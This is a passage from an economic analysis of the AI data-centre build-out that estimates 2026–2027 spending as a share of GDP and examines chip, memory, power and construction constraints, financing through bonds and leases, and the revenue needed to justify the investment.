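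Higher estimates start from companies' reported capital expenditure. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. That is 2.4% of US GDP, or 1.7% if about 70% of the spending is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put American technology companies' spending at $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, which also seems to include data centres abroad.

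Not all capital expenditure is for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which only $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. But these totals can miss data centres that other companies build and hyperscalers rent. Meta has agreed to fund only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease.

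Timing explains much of the remaining gap. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and just over $210 billion in the third, an increase of nearly 60% in six months. If Epoch AI's wider measure grew at the same pace, it would have reached a little over 2% of GDP by the third quarter.

The broadest count comes from Dylan Patel, who told the Dwarkesh Podcast that worldwide capital expenditure would slightly exceed $1 trillion in 2026. If 70% of that were in the United States, the US share would also be a little over 2% of US GDP. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at close to $750 billion. That is less than Van Nieuwerburgh's total for just five companies, perhaps because the two sources count leases or companies' financial years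 differently.

| What the estimate covers | 2026 spending | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment inside the United States, first quarter (Epoch AI) | about $450 billion a year | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Four hyperscalers' plans, worldwide (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourteen listed operators, worldwide (Arnold) | about $750 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide (Van Nieuwerburgh) | over $800 billion | 2.4% | 0.6% |
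| All companies, worldwide (Patel) | just over $1 trillion | 3% | 0.8% |

Chip sales offer a rough check on Patel's trillion-dollar figure. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales come to roughly $430 billion a year. If computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of a data centre, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, the sites that house those chips cost about $630 billion a year. Data centres using chips from Google, Amazon and other suppliers would have to account for most of the rest of the trillion, which seems plausible.

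### What companies plan for 2027

None of the big companies has given a firm figure for 2027, but all the hints are of higher spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than its $220 billion for 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase on its $195–205 billion. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. These run over several years and include energy and inventory, but they are more informative than phrases like "meaningfully more".

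Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027. That would be about 2.9% of US GDP, or 2% excluding the roughly 30% that goes abroad. Patel expects about $2 trillion worldwide, also counting suppliers of chips, energy and data centres. That would be nearly 6% of US GDP, but 1.5% of world output.

The four companies' combined spending guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped slightly in October because Microsoft cut its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), so the cut is little evidence that Microsoft wants to spend less.

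### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. He scales this up from a 200-megawatt campus for training AI, which costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. After cooling and other overheads, the campus has enough electricity for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at roughly $4 million per rack.

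Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt are similar. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, published in 2025, gives roughly $50 billion. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027, which, with his spending totals, implies $35–40 billion per gigawatt. The split between construction and equipment is less settled. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimates equipment spending at three times construction spending, while Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio is a little over two if power infrastructure counts as construction. Applied to the same construction data, the BIS ratio would give a total about a quarter higher than Van Nieuwerburgh's.

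At $41 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of US GDP would pay for about 80 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year, or 66 at the higher price of $50 billion. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the US has about 57 gigawatts installed. Spending a tenth of GDP would therefore add more capacity every year than the country now has. A tenth of world GDP would pay for about 300 gigawatts a year, ten times what Patel expects the world to add in 2026.

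### The 183-gigawatt projection

In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, the United States completes 183 gigawatts of new capacity between 2025 and 2032, or about 23 gigawatts a year. Investment over those eight years totals $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP. With a tenth of GDP, builders could complete the same capacity in about two and a quarter years, if they could get the parts and the power.

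The 183 gigawatts would cost only $7.5 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. Most of the other $2.8 trillion presumably goes on projects that are under way by 2032 but finish later. Spending in 2025 and 2026 was well below the projection's average of 3.63% of GDP, so the last six years would have to average about 4%. That is still far below a tenth, even though many people consider the projection wildly high.

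Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft used a simpler method. It took announced and planned projects from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which combines commercial databases with maps of power lines and fibre, and arrived at about 200 gigawatts over 2026–2032. At the same cost per gigawatt, that came to $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. The September version relies on a consulting firm's records of thousands of projects and estimates how many will ever open. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the breakdown:

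| Outcome in the September scenario | Capacity | Share of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Completed by 2032 | 182.8 gigawatts | 35% |
| Completed after 2032 | 117.2 gigawatts | 22% |
| Never completed | 226.9 gigawatts | 43% |

The total depends heavily on these shares. If another tenth of the pipeline opened by 2032 instead of never opening, investment would rise by about $2.2 trillion, or roughly 0.8% of GDP a year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the original scenario would cost $12.6 trillion and average 4.4% of GDP. Developers' announcements are also a poor guide to what they will build, because a company can announce a data centre long before it has a customer or a power supply.

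An October revision raised the capacity to 188 gigawatts but lowered the cost to nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year. Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, takes the changes between drafts as a reason to distrust any single version. He also objects to people treating the projection as a forecast. It is a scenario that works out what follows from its assumptions, and a forecast would also have to allow for prices, shortages, politics and companies changing their minds. Greenstein thinks spending of nearly 3% of GDP is unlikely, but finds 1.6%, half the revised figure, plausible.

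His lower figure of 1.6% seems hard to reconcile with spending that has probably passed 2% already. It could still be right as an average over eight years if the boom ends in a few years, or if much of the current spending isn't on American data centres. But anyone who expects 1.6% should expect spending to fall soon from today's level.

BloombergNEF, an energy research group, also has a somewhat lower projection. It expects American data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, according to Inside Climate News, whereas adding 183 gigawatts to the existing 57 would give 240 by 2032. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because data centres rarely draw all the power they could. BloombergNEF had also raised its estimate by 83% in six months, so forecasters may not agree for long.

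### Railways, roads and chips

Van Nieuwerburgh compares his projection with earlier American building booms, each measured as an average share of GDP over its main years. He ranks the AI build-out above all of them, including the canals. The figures below for electrification and highways come from his March draft, and those for railways and telecoms come from the September version.

| Building boom | Average yearly share of US GDP |
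|---|---|
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI build-out, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.63% |
| AI build-out, buildings and power only (projected) | about 1.2% |

The historical figures are rough. Between March and September, the telecoms figure rose from 0.8% to 1.10%, and the railway figure fell from 2.4% to 2.24% as the period it covered changed. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that he had compiled the series on different bases and the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

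That omission matters because the AI figure includes servers, which are a data centre's equivalent of rolling stock. Counting only buildings and power, which would be closer to counting only track, cuts the AI build-out to about 1.2% of GDP, smaller than the railways or the highways and about the size of electrification. The larger figure is still the right one for judging whether the country can afford the build-out, but the claim that AI exceeds every earlier boom depends heavily on including the chips. The comparison also leaves out Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, which was larger, at about 4% of GDP a year on Aschenbrenner's figures.

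Chips also don't last as long as railways. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. A railway embankment from 1880 could still carry trains in 1930, so even builders who overestimated demand left something others could use. If demand for AI falls short, the buildings and power connections may have other uses, but most of the money will have gone on equipment that loses value quickly.

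Because computing equipment has a short life, spending also has to continue after the build-out is complete. Replacing the equipment in 183 gigawatts of data centres every six years, at today's prices, would cost about $850 billion a year without adding to the country's data-centre capacity. That would be close to 2% of GDP in 2032 if GDP grew 5% a year in current dollars.

The effect is even larger at a tenth of GDP. Suppose the United States built 80 gigawatts of data centres a year for six years, with prices and GDP constant. In the seventh year, replacing the first year's equipment would take about two-thirds of the budget, leaving enough for only about 25 gigawatts of new capacity. Compute would still grow much faster than power capacity. If price-performance continued to improve 49% a year, each dollar spent on replacement chips would buy about eleven times as much computing as it did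 six years earlier. Replacement would therefore be useful for recursive self-improvement, but it would keep spending high for as long as anyone wanted to stay at the frontier.

### What would have to shrink

Total American private investment, including houses, factories, machinery, software and research, is usually about 18% of GDP. AI investment of a tenth of GDP would be more than half of that.

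To go from 2% of GDP to a tenth, the United States would have to spend another 8% of GDP on data centres. Spending by households, businesses and government, plus exports minus imports, adds up to GDP, so another part would have to take a smaller share. If the whole 8% came from household consumption, which is about 68% of GDP, consumption would have to fall by nearly an eighth. If it came from other private investment, that investment would halve, with half as many homes and factories built and half as much equipment bought by companies outside AI.

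Imports can relieve some of this pressure. If half the extra spending went on foreign goods and exports didn't rise to match, the trade deficit would widen by 4% of GDP, and Americans would have to give up only the other 4%. The deficit would rise from about 3% of GDP now to about 7%, above the 2006 peak of just under 6%. Other countries would have to accept American debt or shares in return for the goods. The true cost in foreign goods may be smaller than trade figures show, since Epoch AI estimates that official statistics omit most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States.

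The world as a whole cannot take this route, because it has nobody to import from. Global investment is about a quarter of world output, so spending a tenth of output on compute would take around two-fifths of that investment unless world consumption fell.

Spending on everything other than AI investment can grow even as its share of GDP falls, because the economy grows. The table shows what would happen to that spending if AI investment rose from 2% to 10% of GDP and real GDP grew 2.2% a year. It leaves out any help from imports.

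| Time taken to reach a tenth | Growth in GDP | Change in the rest of the economy's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | down 4% |
| 5 years | 12% | up 2% |
| 10 years | 24% | up 14% |

If AI spending rose to a tenth of GDP over a decade, the adjustment would be fairly comfortable. Over five years, AI would absorb nearly all economic growth, and other spending would barely keep up with population growth. Over two years, other spending would have to fall in absolute terms, roughly as it does in a severe recession, although data-centre builders would be hiring.

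Spending a tenth of GDP on data centres is possible. An extra 8% of GDP would raise US private investment to 26%, still far below China's total investment of over 40%. But Chinese households have long consumed a much smaller share of output. American households would have to cut their share quickly, either by choice or because higher prices and interest rates forced them to. They would accept this more readily if AI were already raising their incomes.

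AI spending may have begun to displace other investment. Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* that the consultancy Pantheon found a "worryingly broad-based" decline in equipment investment outside AI. Data centres could be causing the decline by bidding up the price of equipment and credit. But it might equally have happened without them, in which case AI has been using resources that would otherwise have stood idle, at little cost to everyone else.

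Prices are a better indication, because idle resources don't usually become more expensive. According to Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the build-out is raising the cost of workers, electricity, commercial property and consumer products that contain chips, and is reducing the construction of houses and apartment buildings. If this is happening with AI spending at around 2% of GDP, expanding by another few percentage points will probably cost more than current prices suggest, since builders will have to outbid other users for the same electricians and transformers.

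## Whether chips, power and construction can keep pace with the money

If buyers spend twice as much on a fixed supply of chips, they get the same chips at twice the price. Given time, suppliers produce more, and how much more depends on the elasticity of supply, s, the percentage rise in output when the price rises by one percent. Spending is price times quantity, so when spending rises m-fold,

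quantity rises by a factor of m^(s/(1+s))

price rises by a factor of m^(1/(1+s))

If the price elasticity of supply, s, is 0.5, doubling the spending buys 26% more and raises the price by 59%. If s is 3, it buys 68% more. Supply responds much more over five years than over one, because factories take years to build.

An AI data centre needs processors, memory, packaging, electricity and people to build it. Spending more on processors adds no compute without the memory to go with them, so the scarcest of these inputs limits how fast compute can grow.

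### Chip factories and the machines inside them

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. According to SemiWiki, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, says a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". A factory that TSMC starts today may not reach full output until 2029 to 2031.

TSMC spent $40–41 billion on new capacity in 2025, and by October its plan for 2026 had reached $60–64 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report and transcript of its earnings call. It has nearly 20 fabs under way worldwide and expects to more than double capacity for its newest, 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It has also decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. That would be less than two years after the announcement, although full output would take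 longer.

The machines that the fabs need are also scarce. TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would have to buy nearly doubled in about six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of an investor call, reports rising prices for machines, materials and labour. Some of TSMC's extra spending is therefore going on higher prices instead of more capacity.

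박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. AI compute has grown far faster because each generation of chips does more and because TSMC has moved production from other products to AI. TSMC now has less production left to move, since high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary server processors, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if that category took over all of TSMC's production, it would grow by less than 50%. After that, growth would have to come from new fabs and better chips.

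TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. It has said it will still keep its prices stable, according to Morales (2026) in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before*. When a supplier holds its price below what buyers would pay during a shortage, it has to ration what it sells, so an AI company with plenty of money may still get fewer chips than it wants.

### Packaging

A finished AI processor is several pieces of silicon joined into one package with its memory. TSMC's main method for joining them is called CoWoS. In July, TSMC described its CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", and outside packaging firms are expanding to help (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), capacity was still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced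 production and packaging. Amazon had recently gained a larger share of the 3-nanometre capacity for its own AI chips.

t.media reports that demand for CoWoS is growing about 80% a year and that TSMC is trying to triple its capacity. At that rate, demand would absorb the whole expansion in less than two years.

### Memory, and what happened to phones

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. Phones and laptops also use DRAM, to hold data while they are working. Memory makers can therefore shift supply from other customers to AI customers, and in 2026 they did so on a large scale.

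The market research firm IDC estimates that AI supply agreements and locked-in orders now account for about half of the world's available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the memory used for storage (Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). In its December forecast, IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, and the average phone price to rise 28.7% and then 16.5%, to $682. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% and then 11.2% over the same two years, and PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027.

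Together, the phone figures imply that buyers will spend about 13% more in 2027 than in 2025 and get a quarter fewer phones. The average price rises somewhat more than the price of any given model, because the cheapest phones are disappearing. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027. That fall is larger than the fall in the whole market, so the number of phones above $200 rises slightly. Some of those will be phones that used to cost less than $200.

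Professional forecasters badly underestimated the memory shortage. IDC warned in December 2025 that AI demand was outstripping supply, but the price rises it then thought possible were modest (Thurrott, *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*). By February, it expected prices to rise 14% (I-Connect007, *Global Smartphone Market Set to Fall 13% in 2026 Amid Memory Shortage*). In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a rise almost twice as large.

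| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | down 2.9–5.2% | up 3–8% |
| February 2026 | down 12.9% | up 14% |
| August 2026 | down 16.7% | up 27.6% |
| December 2026 | down 14% | up 28.7% |

In February, IDC expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. It now expects no relief until the second half of 2028, with new capacity going to AI and servers first.

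AI companies outbid phone makers and so could get far more memory than the factories had planned to make for them. But if AI already has half of the capacity, its share can at most double, and that would leave no memory for anyone else. AI companies also pay the higher prices, so some of the increase in data-centre spending in 2026 has probably gone on more expensive memory rather than more compute.

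### Electricity and builders

A 200-megawatt campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that it needs its own substations and high-voltage connections. At that rate, the 183 gigawatts he projects would be enough for about 155 million households. Companies can't avoid much of the construction by putting new chips in old buildings, because many existing sites would need extensive refitting. A traditional rack of servers draws 5–10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack draws well over 100.

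A site that can't get a grid connection can generate its own power with gas turbines, if manufacturers have any available. Whether it uses the grid or turbines, a data centre also needs transformers to lower the voltage to a level its equipment can use. A missing transformer can leave an otherwise complete data centre idle.

Power infrastructure costs only $0.4 billion, or about 5% of the total, for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. If the campus's $5.6 billion of computing equipment loses its value evenly over six years, a year of waiting for electricity loses the company more than $900 million. A company whose chips had already arrived would save money even if it paid three times the normal price to get power equipment a year sooner. AI companies can outbid almost anyone for turbines and transformers, much as they did for memory, but the total supply grows only when manufacturers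 expand.

Builders and electricians are in a similar position. Late deliveries helped to reduce Microsoft's spending plan for 2026, but only by about 3%. Construction delays seem to be a minor obstacle so far, though local refusals of permits could change that.

TSMC would be left with idle fabs if its customers had nowhere to plug in their chips, so it sent teams to inspect American data-centre construction and power supplies. Wei said in October that the feedback was good and that the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 reports that TSMC still expected demand to exceed supply after allowing for its customers' power and finances. A company that sells chips has reasons to sound confident, but TSMC is also risking $60 billion a year on this forecast. Its findings suggest that chips will be scarcer than electricity in 2027.

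### Why bigger projects take longer

A laboratory can rent a few hundred more chips within a week, but getting a hundred million would require building fabs first. Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale, from planning a project to using the result, in the analysis behind its trillion-dollar-cluster forecast, which uses figures up to mid-2025.

| Main constraint | A laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
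|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows on average by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though companies can sometimes build much faster. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion project may take four to five years.

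Epoch AI started with OpenAI's compute, worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The lead time for a single expansion grows by less than two years over this period, but the delays add up because Epoch AI assumes that investors will fund each expansion only after seeing how much money the previous one makes. Each 2.2-fold expansion adds about four months to the lead time, so the first arrives four months late, the second adds another eight months of delay, the third another twelve, and so on. Five expansions bring OpenAI to nearly $800 billion, about five years behind schedule.

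The result is sensitive to the rule. Epoch AI says the increase could plausibly be four months per tenfold instead of eight, though it uses a full year elsewhere. At four months, the total delay would be under two years.

Spending in 2026 has been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's compute commitments have grown faster than 2.2-fold, and Alphabet has committed to purchases several years ahead without waiting to see what this year's data centres earn. TSMC is building many fabs at once. If companies overlap projects like this, they wait through each lead time only once, and most of the five-year delay disappears.

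The lead times look about right. Epoch AI expected the world to need new fabs once compute investment reached about $300 billion. Investment is now well past that, and chips are in short supply. GATE doesn't explicitly model these lead times, so its investment path is even less realistic than its adjustment costs suggest.

Chipmakers' own investment is probably the best guide to supply at the end of the decade, because construction of the fabs needed in 2029 has to start soon. Spending a tenth of world output on data centres would mean adding about ten times as many gigawatts a year as in 2026. Dylan Patel expects yearly additions to grow 67% between 2026 and 2027, and at that rate they would reach the tenfold level in about four and a half years. TSMC's investment is expected to grow more slowly. Analysts expect it to be about $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion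 and UBS $90 billion, which are increases of 20–45% on this year. TSMC can get more out of its existing fabs, and other chipmakers could help, but nobody seems to be preparing for a tenfold increase.

### Whether the trends can last until 2030

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argued that training compute could keep growing four- to fivefold a year for the rest of the decade. The largest models of 2030 would then use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI named shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, but found no single compelling reason to expect one before 2030. It expected electricity needs to be manageable, partly because companies could spread training across several data centres.

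Epoch AI's two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because one covers the largest training runs and the other a laboratory's whole stock of compute. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's installed AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster than that because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the total while it was in progress. But the total would grow only about 64-fold in five years. If training compute grew 1,000-fold in that time and runs stayed the same length, a single run in 2030 would use nearly 40% of the world's AI computing power. That might be physically possible for one company, but several could hardly do it at once.

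Keeping to the trend this way is also bad for recursive self-improvement, because it leaves fewer chips for experiments and AI researchers. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expected that laboratories could keep this up for only another year or two.

The evidence from 2026 favours the optimistic forecast so far. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold that *AI in 2030* forecast for installed capacity. The shortages of 2026 have made that growth more expensive but haven't stopped it. However, AI has already taken much of the capacity that could be diverted from phones and PCs, so the growth will be harder to sustain from 2028 to 2030.

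### AI that helps to build chips

AI could relieve these shortages by speeding up chip design, fab operations or data-centre construction. Design is the easiest to speed up, because engineers do most of it on computers. A better design would make every chip a fab produced more powerful, without any new buildings. But a fab still has to make the new chips, and designers still need physical tests to find some mistakes.

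Manufacturing is much slower to change. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025, and three quarters later they brought in only 8% of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Customers are already working with TSMC on the next generation, which should enter volume production in 2028. If an AI system invented a better process today, that process would probably have to wait behind both generations unless TSMC changed its plans.

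Epoch AI suggests that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs, but calls this very speculative. Making the robots would also require factories. Machines for upgrading a fab take 12–18 months to arrive, so faster construction would help only if the site would otherwise not be ready by then.

Software can improve much faster than fabs can be built. A laboratory can copy a better algorithm to all its chips in a day, although it may need a few months to train a new model with it. Even if AI halved the roughly four years that a fab takes to reach full output, software that doubled in efficiency every two months would improve about 4,000-fold in the remaining two years. That doubling time is the slower of Eth and Davidson's guesses for fully automated research. Sceptics doubt that software could keep doubling for that long without more chips for experiments.

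The quickest way to increase chip supply would probably be to get more out of existing fabs. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and raising the output of its production lines. AI could plausibly help with both within months, but the gains would run out once nearly every chip worked and every machine was busy.

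## Whether investors will supply the money

Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after covering its day-to-day costs. Capital expenditure by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet totalled about $97 billion in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. If that cash flow stayed near its present level, spending a tenth of US GDP on data centres would require roughly $2.5 trillion a year from other sources.

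### Bonds, leases and special-purpose companies

Bonds are the simplest source of outside money. A company with a strong credit rating can borrow cheaply, but must repay the money whatever happens to the data centre. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, the economist Storm cites a JP Morgan projection that data centres would need about $700 billion in 2026, which cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably cover. The projection for 2030 was over $1.4 trillion, more than those markets could currently handle. A tenth of US GDP is more than twice the 2030 figure.

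According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers' extra computing to cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with outside capital supplying over half. About $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market.

Meta's Hyperion project is an example of the newer arrangements. It will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, which presumably excludes most of the chips. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025, their joint venture borrowed $27 billion through special-purpose companies, which exist only to hold the project and its debts. Meta will rent the data centre, and the rent will repay the lenders.

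Lenders want decades of steady rent, while Meta wants to be able to leave if the building goes out of date. The contract therefore gives Meta five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, with the option to leave at each renewal. If Meta leaves, the venture sells the property, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. American accounting rules let Meta keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now. The arrangement costs at least one percentage point more in interest than an ordinary Meta bond, or over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the extra interest is worth it to Meta because investors put a higher value on software companies that own few buildings.

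Debt makes up 90% of the project's value, compared with 25% on Meta's own books. A 10% fall in the property's value would wipe out the owners' stake, and the lenders would bear any further loss that Meta's guarantee didn't cover. Many such projects have only one tenant, and the tenants depend on a few AI laboratories. If demand fell, a hyperscaler could keep using its own data centres and give up the ones it rents. A building that can't power and cool newer chips could become obsolete long before its owners repay a 20-year loan.

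Nobody has a reliable total for these obligations. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion don't appear on their balance sheets. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he said on a Brookings podcast that about $1.4 trillion of debt is already in such structures, and that banks hold roughly half of it. A Chicago Booth analysis puts the amounts much lower, at about $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and other assets. The definitions probably differ, and the $200 billion is a guess.

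Chips make worse collateral than buildings, so their suppliers sometimes share the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors put up $34.5 billion for racks of chips that Anthropic leases. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the $30 billion of senior debt, and the larger part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Investors will evidently lend against Anthropic's future without an established company's guarantee, but they charge considerably more interest.

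### What a tenth of GDP would have to earn

An investor who requires a return of r on a chip that lasts n years needs each dollar to bring back

r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

every year, after running costs. At 15% over four years, that is 35 cents. The 15% and the four-year life come from Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Companies' accounts generally assume six years, and a less demanding investor might accept 10%.

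The table applies these figures to spending of $3.3 trillion a year, a tenth of US GDP, with prices and GDP held constant. Two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment and one-third on buildings and power, which last 20 years. Running costs are set at a quarter of revenue, which is a guess and may be too low for companies that also pay researchers and sales staff.

| Chip life | Required return | Yearly revenue per $100 invested | Yearly revenue needed after one year of spending | After four years of spending |
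|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10% | $26 | $0.8 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 6 years | 15% | $31 | $1.0 trillion | $4.0 trillion |
| 4 years | 10% | $33 | $1.1 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| 4 years | 15% | $38 | $1.3 trillion | $5.0 trillion |

After four years, AI would have to bring in revenue equal to 10–15% of US GDP, though some of that could come from customers abroad. If the whole world spent a tenth of its output on data centres, the required revenue would be $13–19 trillion, or between a quarter and two-fifths of what employers now pay their workers.

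The table also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year. If its earnings fell by a third a year, roughly in line with the improvement in new chips, it would have to earn 54% of its price in the first year instead of 35%. Investors would then find out quite early whether they had made a mistake.

Van Nieuwerburgh is more pessimistic. He estimates that the American build-out would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return, according to the Reuters report *Analysis-AI’s race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026). That build-out averages only 3.2% of GDP a year. If the revenue needed rose in proportion to spending, a build-out costing a tenth of GDP would need about $11 trillion a year, or a quarter of US GDP in 2032.

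Current revenue is far smaller. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic's had reached $30 billion by the end of March. The two add up to $80 billion, although Anthropic's has probably grown since March. Hyperscalers also earn money from AI through cloud services and advertising, but some of their cloud revenue comes from these same laboratories. On the table's assumptions, the $1 trillion that the world is investing in 2026 would need to earn $260–380 billion a year, so even present spending depends on revenue growing rapidly.

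Revenue would have to double six times to grow from $80 billion to $5 trillion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost triple that of a year earlier, and if both companies kept tripling their revenue every year, they would reach $5 trillion in just under four years. Very few businesses of any size have grown that fast for that long, and none has done it from a base of $80 billion.

### What companies must believe

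Wachter and Wachter use current investment to infer the AI productivity that companies expect. In their model, the amount of capital that companies in the AI sector want rises in proportion to the sector's productivity.

In 2022, the five large hyperscalers spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume this was just enough to replace the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, which puts the total at $620 billion. Actual and expected spending for 2024–2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. That money has to pay for the expansion and for four years of replacements. If B is the factor by which productivity has risen, then

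2,452 = 620 × [(B − 1) + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × B]

and B is about 2.7. The result is moderately sensitive to the inputs. The 2027 spending is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, and if it only matched 2026, B would be 2.4. With a six-year chip life, B would be 2.3.

They then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the probabilities in the table are assumptions.

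| Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

The first row counts against the expectation that compute will keep growing. Investment falls to less than half of the $1.09 trillion expected for 2027, even though AI works and nobody has made a mistake, because companies have finished building what the boom justified. In the last row, investment settles at about a tenth of today's US GDP, but the economy has grown so much by then that this is only around 6% of it. Investment could be higher for a few years while companies were still expanding.

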